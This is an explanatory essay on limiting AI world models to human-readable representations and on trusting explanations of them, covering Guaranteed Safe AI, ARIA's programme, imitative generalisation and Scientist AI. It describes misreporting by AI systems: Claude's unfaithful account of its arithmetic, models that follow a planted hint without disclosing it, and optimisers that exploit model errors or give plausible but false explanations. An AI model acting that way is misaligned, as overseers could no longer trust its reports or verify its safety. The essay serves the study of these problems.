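# Whether AI world models can be limited to human-understandable representations, and how far explanations of them can be trusted

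## World models, human-understandable representations and faithful explanations

A world model represents the state of an environment and how that state changes. People and machines use world models to predict what will happen or to plan what to do. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality and try out actions on it before they act. AI systems now learn such models from video, sensor readings, robot logs and text.

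A learned model can predict well even when nobody knows what its internal numbers represent. This becomes a problem when the model guides decisions, because people who want to check an AI system's plan need to know what its world model predicts and why. Can developers limit the world model to representations that people understand without sacrificing too much of its usefulness? Where they can't, or choose not to, how far can people trust an explanation of what the model computes?

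Researchers use "world model" in different senses. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, defines the core sense as a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. People who build planning agents ask whether such a model leads to better decisions. In computer vision, the term often means a generator of video or 3D scenes, which may be judged by the quality of its pictures. A model that produces good pictures may still be poor for making decisions. Zhang and colleagues warn, for example, that a generated building can look sound but have no stable structure underneath.

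### One falling ball, two models

Suppose someone drops a ball from a height of 20 metres. A physicist's model of the fall has two quantities that change, the height h and the velocity v (with upward counted as positive), and one constant, the acceleration due to gravity g, roughly 10 metres per second squared. Ignoring air resistance, the rule for a short time step Δt is:

new h = h + v·Δt − ½·g·Δt²

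new v = v − g·Δt

After a tenth of a second, the state (h, v) has changed from (20, 0) to (19.95, −1). Anyone who remembers some school physics can say what each symbol stands for, measure that quantity, and notice if the value of g is wrong.

Now suppose an engineer trains a neural network on videos of falling balls until it predicts the next frames correctly. Its state is a list of numbers too, but nobody chose what they should stand for. Say the list has two entries, which start at (20, 20) and a tenth of a second later are (18.95, 20.95). The first entry is height plus velocity and the second is height minus velocity, so half their sum is the height. Training for prediction alone does not favor h and v over this pair, because each pair determines the other and both yield the same forecasts. A real network may well spread the information over hundreds of numbers and mix it in ways that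 simple arithmetic cannot undo.

In the example, velocity is a latent variable, a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations although nobody observes it directly. No single video frame shows it. An ontology is the set of things, properties and relations that a person or system uses to describe the world. The physicist's ontology contains a ball, a height, a velocity and gravity. The two-number network is an opaque model, meaning that it predicts well but people don't know what its internal parts mean. It stops being opaque once somebody works out the sums.

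In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on videos of moving systems, including a double pendulum, in which one swinging arm hangs from another. Each frame held 49,152 numbers. The team trained a network to predict the next frames through a much narrower layer, then used the geometry of that layer's activity to estimate how many independent variables the motion required. They then trained a second network to compress the state into that many variables. The standard physics description of a double pendulum uses four variables, an angle and an angular velocity for each arm. Columbia Engineering (2022) reported that the program's estimate was 4.7, which the team considered close enough.

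The researchers then tried to identify the four variables. Two corresponded loosely to the angles of the arms. The team compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations of known quantities, but found no match. Each time they restarted the program, it again found four variables, but different ones.

Even in textbook mechanics, the same system can be described with different variables. For a single pendulum, Chen and colleagues offer kinetic and potential energy as an alternative to angle and angular velocity, although the energies do not specify which way the arm is swinging. Developers can steer a network towards more familiar variables. In *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024), the learned variables change smoothly over time, as angles do, while those of a baseline method jump abruptly. The smoother variables resemble the human quantities more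 closely but still do not correspond to them directly.

### When a language model contains a world model

A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and its designers give it no separate module for the world, so the claim that it contains a world model is a claim about its internal activity. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) makes that claim testable. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network converts camera images into motor commands. The network contains a world model if some simple function g, applied to the network's internal state z, gives the robot's place on a floor plan. In symbols, g(z) ≈ φ(w), where w is the real living room and φ maps the room to the plan. The function g has to be simple, in practice often linear, because a complicated enough g could do all the modelling itself.

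They add conditions that rule out trivial cases. The input must not already contain the model in equally simple form. This condition is easier to violate than it seems, because counts of which words occur near each other already roughly indicate which capital belongs to which country. Finding geography inside a language model therefore doesn't show that the network computed it. The task also should not force the result, as it would if a network trained to label the mood of a text represented mood.

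The last condition is that the network's later layers use the representation, which researchers can test by altering it and observing the output. In 2017 Radford and colleagues did this with a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative text when they fixed the neuron's value at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar intervention on the company's model, Claude. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude activated features for Texas. The researchers replaced these with the features for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

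The Texas experiment is good evidence that the language model uses an internal representation. But it reveals only a stored fact, which is much less than a model of how things change. Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions out of their definition, so a language model might pass their test and still lack the kind of world model that planning requires. They also expect such models to be local, working for one subject but not the next, and to exist alongside rules of thumb.

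Their test can also miss world models. Where nobody can describe the world mathematically, they suggest restricting φ to functions that people can put into words. The restricted test will find a floor plan or a reviewer's mood, but it could easily miss the two unnamed variables of the double pendulum. Failing to find a world model is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

Accurate prediction is not enough to show that a network has a world model either. A lookup table can predict every position in tic-tac-toe, but few people would call the table a model of the game. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted trajectories accurately, even in solar systems it had not been trained on. They then trained it further on a small set of examples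 to output the force on a planet. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should have generalised easily from those examples. Instead, the forces it produced followed a nonsensical law of gravity that differed between slices of the data.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the earlier network's design. It had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random starting code, so neighbouring positions were unrelated symbols when training began. With continuous coordinates and some noise added to the training data, a transformer learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Johannes Kepler had done. When the team also limited its input to the immediate past, it represented forces instead. The original point still holds, because a network's accuracy is little guide to what is inside it. But the newer work suggests that designers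 have more influence over what a network represents than the first result implied, at least for a system as simple as a planet and a sun, where they already knew what to look for.

### What "human-understandable" can mean

A human-understandable representation is one whose parts a suitably trained person can read, connect to things in the world and check. That can be a mild demand or a severe one. At the mild end, an expert can read the notation, perhaps after years of study. A stricter version asks that every part make sense separately. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives the example of a decision tree, a branching series of tests, in which one branch might stand for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Strictest of all is the demand that a person grasp the whole at once, and could take the inputs and work through every calculation in a reasonable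 time. Engineers who build a factory simulation by hand can check any rule in it, and none of them could run the factory in their head. (Lipton calls this strictest property "simulatability", a word that people who study explanations use for something else.)

A model's format does not guarantee that people can understand it. Lipton points out that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. For this reason, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares supposedly readable models, caps the depth of its standard trees and looks for short formulas. Readable parts can also mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, so someone who read the weight as the vaccine's effect could get the sign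 wrong.

A requirement that an AI system be understandable to humans can apply to different parts of the system. If it applies to the world model itself, the model has to represent a falling ball with an equation like a physicist's. If it applies to the reasoning, the state of the ball may stay opaque, but the system has to write out readable steps on the way to its forecast that the ball will land in two seconds. If it applies only to the report, an opaque network can make the forecast, and people receive an explanation in ordinary language. A report is generally the easiest of these to obtain, but it gives the least assurance because it is produced separately and may not match the computation. Even a readable world model needs checking, though. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that a system's developers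 still have to prove. They cite attention, a mechanism that weights parts of the input, which some researchers had presented as a built-in explanation until others cast doubt on it.

### Faithful, plausible and complete explanations

A faithful explanation correctly describes the process that produced the model's output. A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Claude's explanation of its own mental arithmetic can be plausible without being faithful. When Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, Anthropic's researchers found that it uses two parallel paths, one that computes the approximate size of the answer and another that determines its last digit, and combines them to get 95. But when a user asks how it got the answer, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The researchers guess that Claude learned to explain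 arithmetic from explanations people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. They worry that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, might take the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also doubt that strict faithfulness is attainable, since an explanation loses information by simplifying and will differ from the model on some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, likewise treats explanations as simplified approximations of a model's internal workings.

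A complete explanation leaves out nothing that influenced the output. Suppose the physicist's model has a small extra term for air resistance. "The ball lands after about two seconds because gravity accelerates it" is then faithful but incomplete. "The model looked up earlier drops from the same height" would be unfaithful, because the model didn't look anything up. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) treats an explanation that omits detail as less complete but still faithful, provided that what remains is true.

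In practice, it is harder to distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. Researchers sometimes add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. The model switches to that answer but doesn't mention the professor in its written reasoning. Several groups have counted such reasoning as unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that it may only be incomplete, because the written steps can still reflect part of what influenced the answer. The distinction is sound, but if the professor's remark decided the answer, the explanation omits what a person relying on it most needed to know, even if every sentence in it is true. Researchers also disagree about how to test for faithfulness.

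An explanation's simulatability is how much it helps an observer predict what the model will do on other inputs. Experimenters can measure it by showing people an input and an explanation and asking them to guess the output. A simulatable explanation isn't necessarily faithful. An observer who believes that Claude carries the 1 will predict its answers correctly wherever Claude adds correctly, even if Claude uses another method. A useful explanation can also be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its explanations would soon help users make better decisions, even though all of them would be false.

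### Four positions

Researchers disagree mainly about which parts of an AI system should be understandable to humans, and how far explanations of its world model can be trusted.

- One camp would require a world model that people can audit, even for systems whose surroundings are vastly more complicated than a falling ball.
- Another would have the machine search only among explicit theories that people could use themselves, and leave neural networks the job of calculating what those theories imply.
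- A third approach lets the model learn in whatever form training produces, and trains a further component, a reporter, to answer people's questions about what the model represents.
- Others accept opaque models and treat explanations of them as partial evidence, to weigh together with evidence of other kinds.

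## The case for requiring a world model that people can audit

Before an airliner or a nuclear power station can operate, its makers have to show that a serious failure is very unlikely. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard at least as strict for the most capable AI systems, and argues that testing alone can't show that a system meets it. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, but users found ways round its safety measures within a day of its release. Testers can find faults, but finding none tells them little about the inputs they didn't try.

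### A model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal pairs the AI that acts with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier uses the world model to check whether the AI meets the specification. Ideally the verifier produces a formal proof, but the proposal also allows a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure.

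Without a world model, a verifier can only check how an AI's outputs depend on its inputs. It could check that a drone never runs its motors above a certain speed, but not that the drone never hurts anyone. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the plan for a British research programme, suggests limiting the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. To apply that limit, the verifier needs a model that predicts both what the controller will cause and what would happen if it did nothing.

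Suppose a drone has to drop a ball from 20 metres without hitting anyone. The ball lands after two seconds according to the physicist's equations. If nobody moves faster than 1.5 metres per second, the verifier can prove that a drop is safe whenever the nearest person is more than 3 metres from the landing point. Now suppose somebody enters g as 20 instead of 10. In the model, the ball lands after 1.4 seconds, so the verifier approves drops with only 2.1 metres of clearance. The proof contains no mistake, but the real ball still takes two seconds to land, so it can hit someone.

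An auditor could catch that error in the physicist's equations, but probably not in an opaque network. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a world model that is "ideally" interpretable. Dalrymple's own plan goes further and requires the model to be written in a language people understand, because every guarantee depends on the model and teams of people must audit it.

The AI that decides when to drop the ball can stay opaque, because the verifier checks it against the world model, however it was trained. People don't have to follow the proof either, since a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof far too long for anyone to read. The authors suspect that a readable world model will often be easier to build than a readable agent. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well.

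Dalrymple doesn't expect people to settle the model's ontology in advance. The plan cites the essay *The Bitter Lesson*, in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that the world's complexity is endless and that developers should build in only the methods for discovering it. Dalrymple wanted a "meta-ontology", a general framework in which experts and AI assistants could write models of power grids or epidemics and connect them to each other. Differential equations are an existing example of such a framework. Experts would have to understand each model, even if an AI assistant proposed it.

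### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world models by how much safety each would provide if developers could make it work. In the table, a causal model represents what causes what.

| Level | What serves as the world model | What people can check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data | How the AI behaves in tests |
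| 1 | A trained simulator that is itself opaque | Whether its predictions come true |
| 2 | A trained system that generates causal models | Whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed |
| 3 | One or more causal models, which AI may have helped to write | The whole of each model |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | The proof, and the physics it starts from |
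| 5 | Nothing; the safety claim has to hold in every possible world | The claim itself |

The two-number network that predicted the falling ball belongs at level 1. People can judge it only by its record, even if it never makes a bad forecast. Level 2 includes Bengio's plan for a cautious "scientist" AI that infers theories from data. People can check whether such a system gives a high probability to theories they already know, such as Newton's laws, but it may also give some weight to theories that nobody has read. Level 3 is the first level at which experts examine everything in the model, and the physicist's equations would qualify.

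A sound abstraction, at level 4, can omit detail but must allow for everything that could happen. A model that records the ball's height only to the nearest metre is sound if the heights it allows next always include the one the real ball reaches. The authors call this approach very ambitious because producing and verifying such models would take immense computation. Physics alone would not settle every question, since whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn by observation.

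Developers could combine levels in one system. For example, the authors suggest level 5 for sensors and a weaker level for social phenomena. Engineers already write adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers. The authors accept that writing a model by hand may be impossible when an AI system deals directly with human users or the world economy, and that machines would then have to generate it. Dalrymple's programme aimed at levels 2 to 4.

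### When the model has to include people

Dalrymple and colleagues concede that there may be a fundamental trade-off between readability and accuracy. They doubt that anyone can write a readable and highly accurate model of human behaviour, which many world models will have to cover. They point out that a highly accurate one would itself amount to artificial general intelligence.

Their answer is to use a nondeterministic model, which lists what people might do without predicting which of those things they will do. A probabilistic model might give a passer-by a 90% chance of walking on and a 10% chance of stopping. A nondeterministic model lists only the possible behaviours, and the verifier has to show that the AI is safe for every one of them. Such a model can be short, readable and true even if nobody can predict what a particular person will do.

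The drone's verifier already uses a model of this kind, because "nobody moves faster than 1.5 metres per second" covers every route a walker might take. It doesn't cover people who run, but a limit of 10 metres per second, roughly the speed of a sprinter, would. The drone would then need 20 metres of clearance instead of 3, and an empty area of about 1,260 square metres instead of 28. That is no problem on a deserted beach, but on a busy street the drone would never drop the ball. A lower limit would make the drone useful again, but the guarantee would no longer cover a child who runs after a dog. Choosing the limit well requires some of the knowledge about people that the method was meant to do without.

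Limits on how fast people can move are much easier to justify than limits on how they might react to what an AI tells them. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an online defence of the approach, asked how anyone would produce "a sound overapproximation of human psychology", meaning a set of reactions wide enough to include everything people might do. If the set contains every conceivable reaction to a message, some of those reactions will be harmful, and the verifier has to block every message. To exclude any reaction, the modeller needs a psychological theory good enough to show that it won't happen.

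In the online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic predicted that enough caution to ensure safety would lead to paralysis. A defender of the proposal agreed that a system that does nothing was "the most likely failure mode", but thought some ambitious jobs would still be possible, such as building robots that install solar panels without damaging animals or existing structures, and that talk to people only through a highly structured script. The defender also thought that very capable general-purpose chatbots could not be safe until researchers had solved the harder problem of giving AI the right values.

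How much the requirement reduces an AI system's usefulness depends on how the system could cause harm. If it can hurt people only physically, through machines and moving objects, a set of possible behaviours can be wide enough to include what actually happens and still narrow enough to let the system do something useful. Nobody in these discussions offers such a set for systems that could do harm by persuading or misleading people. Without one, the requirement rules out open-ended conversation with the most capable systems, and many people use AI for that kind of conversation.

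### How quickly small errors add up

The authors expect world models to contain errors, and they give a simple formula to account for them. Suppose an AI system acts for n steps, and the chance that the world model is wrong at any one step is at most ε. If the verifier has proved that the system is safe according to the model, then the probability that it is safe in reality is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

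If a model is wrong at one step in a thousand (ε = 0.001), the guarantee over 1,000 steps falls to 0.999^1000, or about 37%. With an error at only one step in a million (ε = 0.000001), it is about 99.9%. But a controller that acts once a second takes 1,000 steps in less than 17 minutes and 86,400 in a day. Over a day, the guarantee for even the one-in-a-million model falls to about 92%.

These figures are minimums. Many errors in a model do no harm, so the real probability of safety may be much higher. The harder problem is knowing ε. Engineers can measure how often a model has been wrong, but the AI system may steer into situations that the past data do not cover. Skalse concedes that a chess program verified against a learned model of the rules "might be targeting these errors" in the model. A system that searches for the highest-scoring plan will tend to find plans that score well only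 because the model is wrong about them.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. This improves the guarantee for each period but doesn't change the total risk over many periods unless people correct the model in between. They would also have a monitor compare the model's predictions with events as they happen and hand control to a simpler backup system if the two diverge. The backup is necessary because some controllers, such as a moving car's, can't be safely switched off. Under the proposal, the guarantee holds only if the model is right, so monitoring is needed to detect signs that it isn't. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* missed this in objecting that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. Monitoring can still detect an error too late. For example, if the model has the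 wrong value of g, the first sign may be that the ball falls too slowly after the drone has released it.

In response to the objection that the world may be too complicated for any adequate model, the paper argues that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. I think this is its best argument for readability, because people can only dispute assumptions they can see.

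They also argue that an AI system that could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. The inference about accuracy is fair, but it doesn't follow that people could read an equally accurate model, as an audit would require.

### Whether the hard problem has only moved

In the same online discussion, a sceptical commenter argued that the proposal takes the hardest step for granted. Harm often depends on latent variables, such as whether a program contains a security flaw that nobody has found. If developers had a model that predicted these variables as well as the AI system does, and people could read its predictions, checking for harm would be comparatively easy, and people could often do it by hand. But getting access to the right variables is the unsolved problem, which researchers call eliciting latent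 knowledge.

Skalse replied that this depends on how developers build the model. If they train an opaque network to predict raw sensor data and then search it for the variables they need, they face that problem, and Skalse would not be optimistic about solving it. They could instead train a network to output those variables directly. People and language models could also write the world model together, so that the variables are in it from the start.

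Neither alternative fully answers the objection. Training a network directly on the variables requires knowing their true values during training, and Skalse would rely on the result only in situations that resemble the training data. The network would also be opaque, which puts it at level 1. A model that people and language models write together can be readable, but the paper on this approach lists predictive accuracy as one of its main challenges.

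The two also disagreed about how much of the world a model has to cover. The commenter thought that predicting only the variables relevant to safety would be about as hard as predicting everything, since almost anything can affect them. Skalse pointed out that engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the Earth's climate. The commenter answered that conventional tools already handle such cases and asked what a new world model would let people check that they can't check now. Skalse gave the example of a detailed model of the human body, which might show whether a new chemical is harmful to swallow. It might therefore help to verify an AI system that designs drugs, even if it leaves out much of what that system has learned.

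The example supports Skalse on breadth, because a model of the body can ignore most of the world. Depth remains difficult, because the model must still recognise every kind of toxicity that the drug designer might produce. The commenter made a similar point about software. A world model that can't tell safe code from code with an unknown flaw would have to block all code, however cautious its designers were. For software, as the commenter accepted, developers can avoid this problem by requiring the AI to supply a proof about the code along with the code itself.

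In a comment about building AI systems from interpretable programs, Skalse also conceded that developers would probably need some uninterpretable components to stay competitive in at least some domains. A readable program for a task might not exist, or might be too hard to find. Skalse still expects readable programs to do much of what people can do, especially where people can explain their reasoning, and thinks partial success would be worthwhile.

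### What became of ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, backed the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million to test these ideas, and made Dalrymple the programme's director. Dalrymple's original thesis, published in February 2024, centred on a "gatekeeper". AI would help experts write an auditable model of a system such as an electricity grid, then search for proofs about a controller for that grid. The controller could operate only within the limits the gatekeeper had verified. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit for the machine-learning work.

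Dalrymple wanted the programme to end with a demonstration in at least one field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. A success might also persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. The thesis favoured fields that scientists already understood in principle and that were not too sensitive to small differences in starting conditions. Those were sensible choices for a first trial, but even a clear success would have been weak evidence about less predictable parts of the world.

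ARIA stopped the machine-learning strand before the trial took place, just as applications were about to close. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, Dalrymple explained that leading AI models had repeatedly exceeded expectations over the previous year, and that many of the necessary abilities were now expected to arrive without ARIA's money. The agency would more likely than not have chosen no winner. It said its "conviction in the vision" was unchanged.

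In 2026 the agency also dropped a planned funding round for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment or operations. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the original aim was to demonstrate a much less risky way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service, but AI had since advanced faster than ARIA had projected, "falsifying the hypothesis" that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. Projects from the first round continued. One team had interviewed more than 80 people working in biopharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper with him, took over as director.

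Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moved the £18 million to tools for writing models, storing them and checking proofs about them. Ammann judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and made society's resilience to AI risks the new priority. The first target is cybersecurity, and the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. ARIA now invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, working in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks the results. An earlier American defence research programme, HACMS, produced formally verified software that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

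ARIA cancelled the main machine-learning award before the work began, citing the pace of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement, so the change of course is not evidence that auditable world models fail. But the demonstration that might have shown such models working in a complex physical system did not take place as planned, and the money has moved to software verification, where the world model can be unusually small. For a piece of software, it may consist of little more than conditions on the inputs and assumptions about what an attacker can do. Verified software would show that AI can produce useful proofs at scale, but it would be much weaker evidence about whether experts can audit a model of an epidemic.

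Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to epidemiology, climate and the wider economy. Because causes in those fields are uncertain, the thesis suggests that verifiers may have to check whether a model is consistent instead of whether it is correct. The drone's model would have passed this weaker test even with g wrongly set to 20.

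## The case for searching only among theories that people can use

Dalrymple's auditors examine a world model after people or machines have written it. Two other proposals involve people earlier, by restricting which theories a machine may choose from while it learns. A theory here is any explicit description of part of the world, such as the physicist's equations for the falling ball or a guide to dog breeds. The machine works through more data than anyone could read, and it should find a theory that people could use themselves.

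Imitative generalisation gives a theory a good score only if people who use it make good predictions. Bengio's Scientist AI favours theories that are short and fit the data, and its designers expect that short theories will usually be readable.

### The husky on the grass

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano devised imitative generalisation, and Beth Barnes explained a simplified version of it with an example about dogs. Suppose a company has a large set of dog photographs labelled by breed and wants to label a new set. Its workers know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart. In the labelled set every husky stands on snow, and no other dog does. In the new set some of the huskies stand on grass.

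A neural network trained on the labelled photographs might learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. It might equally learn that a picture shows a husky if its bottom half is mostly white. Both rules fit the photographs. People would prefer the first even if they had never seen a husky, because they know that a breed name refers to the dog, not the ground.

Imitative generalisation makes that preference part of the search. Call a hypothesis about how to label the photographs z. The machine looks for the hypothesis, z*, that maximises

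log prior(z) + Σ log H(y | x, z)

Here prior(z) is how plausible people find z before they see the data. H(y | x, z) is the probability a person would assign to the label y for photograph x if they took z as true. The sum covers every labelled photograph.

Say people give the wolf description a prior of 1 in 100 and the white-pixel rule 1 in 100,000. Say also that with either one in hand they would give a probability of 90% to the correct label on each of 100 husky photographs. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

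| Hypothesis | log prior | Sum over 100 photographs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | −4.6 | −10.5 | −15.1 |
| A husky is any picture with a mostly white bottom half | −11.5 | −10.5 | −22.0 |

The wolf description wins, and a worker who reads it will recognise a husky on grass.

The prior counts only once, but the sum grows with every photograph. White pixels are easier to spot than a resemblance to wolves, so workers who use the white-pixel rule might assign the right label a slightly higher probability, say 91% instead of 90%. After about 625 husky photographs, that small advantage would cancel the thousandfold difference in plausibility, and the wrong rule would then score higher. Human judgement therefore protects against a bad hypothesis only as long as other hypotheses fit the data almost as well.

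Under the same arithmetic, a strange theory can still win if it predicts better, which helps to answer the common objection that people judge plausibility poorly and need science for exactly that reason. Defenders add that nobody has a better prior to offer than the considered judgement of people with AI assistance, who could adopt a network's prior if they thought it was better.

People can't judge every candidate hypothesis against every photograph, so networks learn to imitate their judgements and the search uses the imitations. Once the search finds z*, people read it and label a random sample of the new photographs. A final network learns from those labels and labels the remaining photographs. People use z* to handle the change from snow to grass, so the final network only labels photographs from the same pool as the ones it learned from.

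That makes its labels good on average, but it doesn't rule out rare disasters. Suppose the network learns from 1,000 human answers, then answers 10,000 questions, and gives a catastrophic answer once in 10,000 times on average. It has about a 90% chance of getting through training without a visible fault, and about a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe afterwards. Christiano accepts that developers would need other methods for such failures.

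### Why the explanation has to do some work

A simpler plan would be to train an oracle, an AI system that answers questions, to explain its predictions, but the explanations could be plausible and still unfaithful. Its trainers would reward accurate predictions and penalise explanations that sounded suspicious. The oracle could label the photographs by looking for snow, print the description of the wolf-like dog, and earn the full reward for both, because nothing connects its explanation to its computation. The problem would become visible when the oracle mislabelled a husky on grass.

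In imitative generalisation, people make the predictions using z, so there is no separate oracle to explain. A hypothesis that reads well but doesn't help them predict scores badly. If the machine selects the white-pixel rule, that rule has to appear in z, where people can see it and object.

This makes z* close to a faithful explanation of the workers' labels, though an incomplete one, since the workers also rely on knowing what a wolf looks like. In practice, z* is less closely tied to their labels, because the search uses networks that imitate people. It might find a text that leads the networks to the right labels but would mean nothing to a real reader. The proposed remedy is to keep asking people about the current best hypothesis and retrain the networks on their answers.

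### What form the theory could take

The hardest question about the scheme is what z should be. Christiano first suggested a few pages of background material. For economic forecasts, these might contain models for extrapolating trends and estimates of important quantities. Anyone can read them, but the predictions would be no better than a person could make after reading them, and probably worse than those of someone who had practised on the data for years.

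Text also conveys some kinds of knowledge poorly. People learn to recognise a breed much more easily from pictures than from a description. Barnes imagined a blind person labelling photographs from written instructions alone. The instructions would have to start with how to find edges among the pixels, and they would be extremely long.

Another option is to let z be a neural network with notes on what its parts do. For example, a note might label neuron 327 as a dog-ear detector. People could then reason from ears, tail and coat to the breed without understanding how the network detects ears. But wrong labels are a danger for any model with named parts. If someone labels the snow detector "husky", every prediction on the labelled photographs stays the same, so people would need to catch the mistake when they set the prior. They would have to notice that snow alone can activate the supposed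 husky detector, without ears or fur, and rate the annotated network as implausible.

Judging plausibility gets much harder as z grows. If z contains 1,000 independent claims and people are 99% sure of each, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Real claims depend on each other, so the correct figure may be very different. People can also hold only a few claims in mind at once.

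Checking a theory's claims in small groups isn't enough. Suppose a theory makes three claims about one roll of a four-sided die: the result is 1 or 2, it is 1 or 3, and it is 2 or 3. Any two of these are true together a quarter of the time, but all three never are. If the last claim is instead that the result is 1, any two are still true together a quarter of the time, and so are all three. Checking how often each pair is true together therefore can't distinguish the impossible theory from the possible one.

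Christiano hoped to get better than human-level predictions by making the theory z as large as a library. Two AI systems would debate what the library implied about a question, quoting short passages from it to a human judge. No person would have read the whole theory, and people could use it only with help from machines.

Christiano later became less confident that such compression would work, and thought that a competitive z would have to look "quite a lot like the weights of a neural network". Geoffrey Irving, who also worked on the idea, thought this was the likely outcome too. People would then have to understand a trained network, which the search was meant to avoid.

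There is some encouraging evidence that people can learn from a neural network. An OpenAI team built Microscope, a collection of images showing what the neurons in several vision networks respond to, and learned a lot from it about how to tell dog breeds apart. The team did not come close to extracting everything a network knows. Barnes described imitative generalisation as more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and the husky search is a thought experiment.

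### Scientist AI: explicit theories and an opaque network

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. People could use it for research, or to check whether an AI agent's planned action is likely to cause harm. The system's world model would generate causal theories and weight each one. An inference network would use the weighted theories to estimate the probability of any answer to any question.

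The weight of a theory T is proportional to

2^(−L) × P(data | T)

where L is the number of bits needed to write T down and P(data | T) is the probability that T gives to the observations. Statisticians call the resulting set of weights a posterior. Each extra bit halves a theory's weight, so if two theories fit the data equally well and one is 10 bits shorter, the system favours it by 2^10, or 1,024, to 1.

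Suppose one theory is the physicist's rule for the falling ball, and another is the same rule with an exception for balls dropped next year. No observation so far distinguishes them, so their relative weights depend only on their lengths. If the exception takes 10 bits to state, the simple rule gets about 99.9% of their combined weight. Ten observations that are each twice as probable under the longer theory would make the weights equal, and more of them would favor the longer theory.

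The system can take a weighted average of different theories' predictions instead of choosing one theory. If two theories have equal weight and only one predicts that a drug is poisonous, the average gives a 50% probability of poisoning. Ordinary training might settle on the other theory and treat the drug as safe. Averaging is one of the proposal's main safety advantages, and it works even if no one can read the theories.

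A neural network has to do the averaging because exact calculation would take far too long. It may be easy to state how likely rain is to make grass wet, but working out from wet grass whether it has rained means considering sprinklers, snow and every other possible cause, under every theory. The authors compare this with Go, which has rules that fit on a page of code but requires a large network to play well. The theories can generate as many practice examples as the developers' budget allows, so the inference network can keep improving without new data from the world.

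But Bengio and colleagues write that the network's answers "will generally remain uninterpretable". They compare the network to a physicist who knows the equations of flowing water but relies on intuition to deal with water in daily life. The network learns to match the theories, which may not describe how it reached a particular answer. If a theory implies that a ball will land after two seconds and the network answers 1.4, the theory is a false explanation of that answer, however readable it is. People could catch this error by doing the calculation themselves, but they need the network for questions where they can't.

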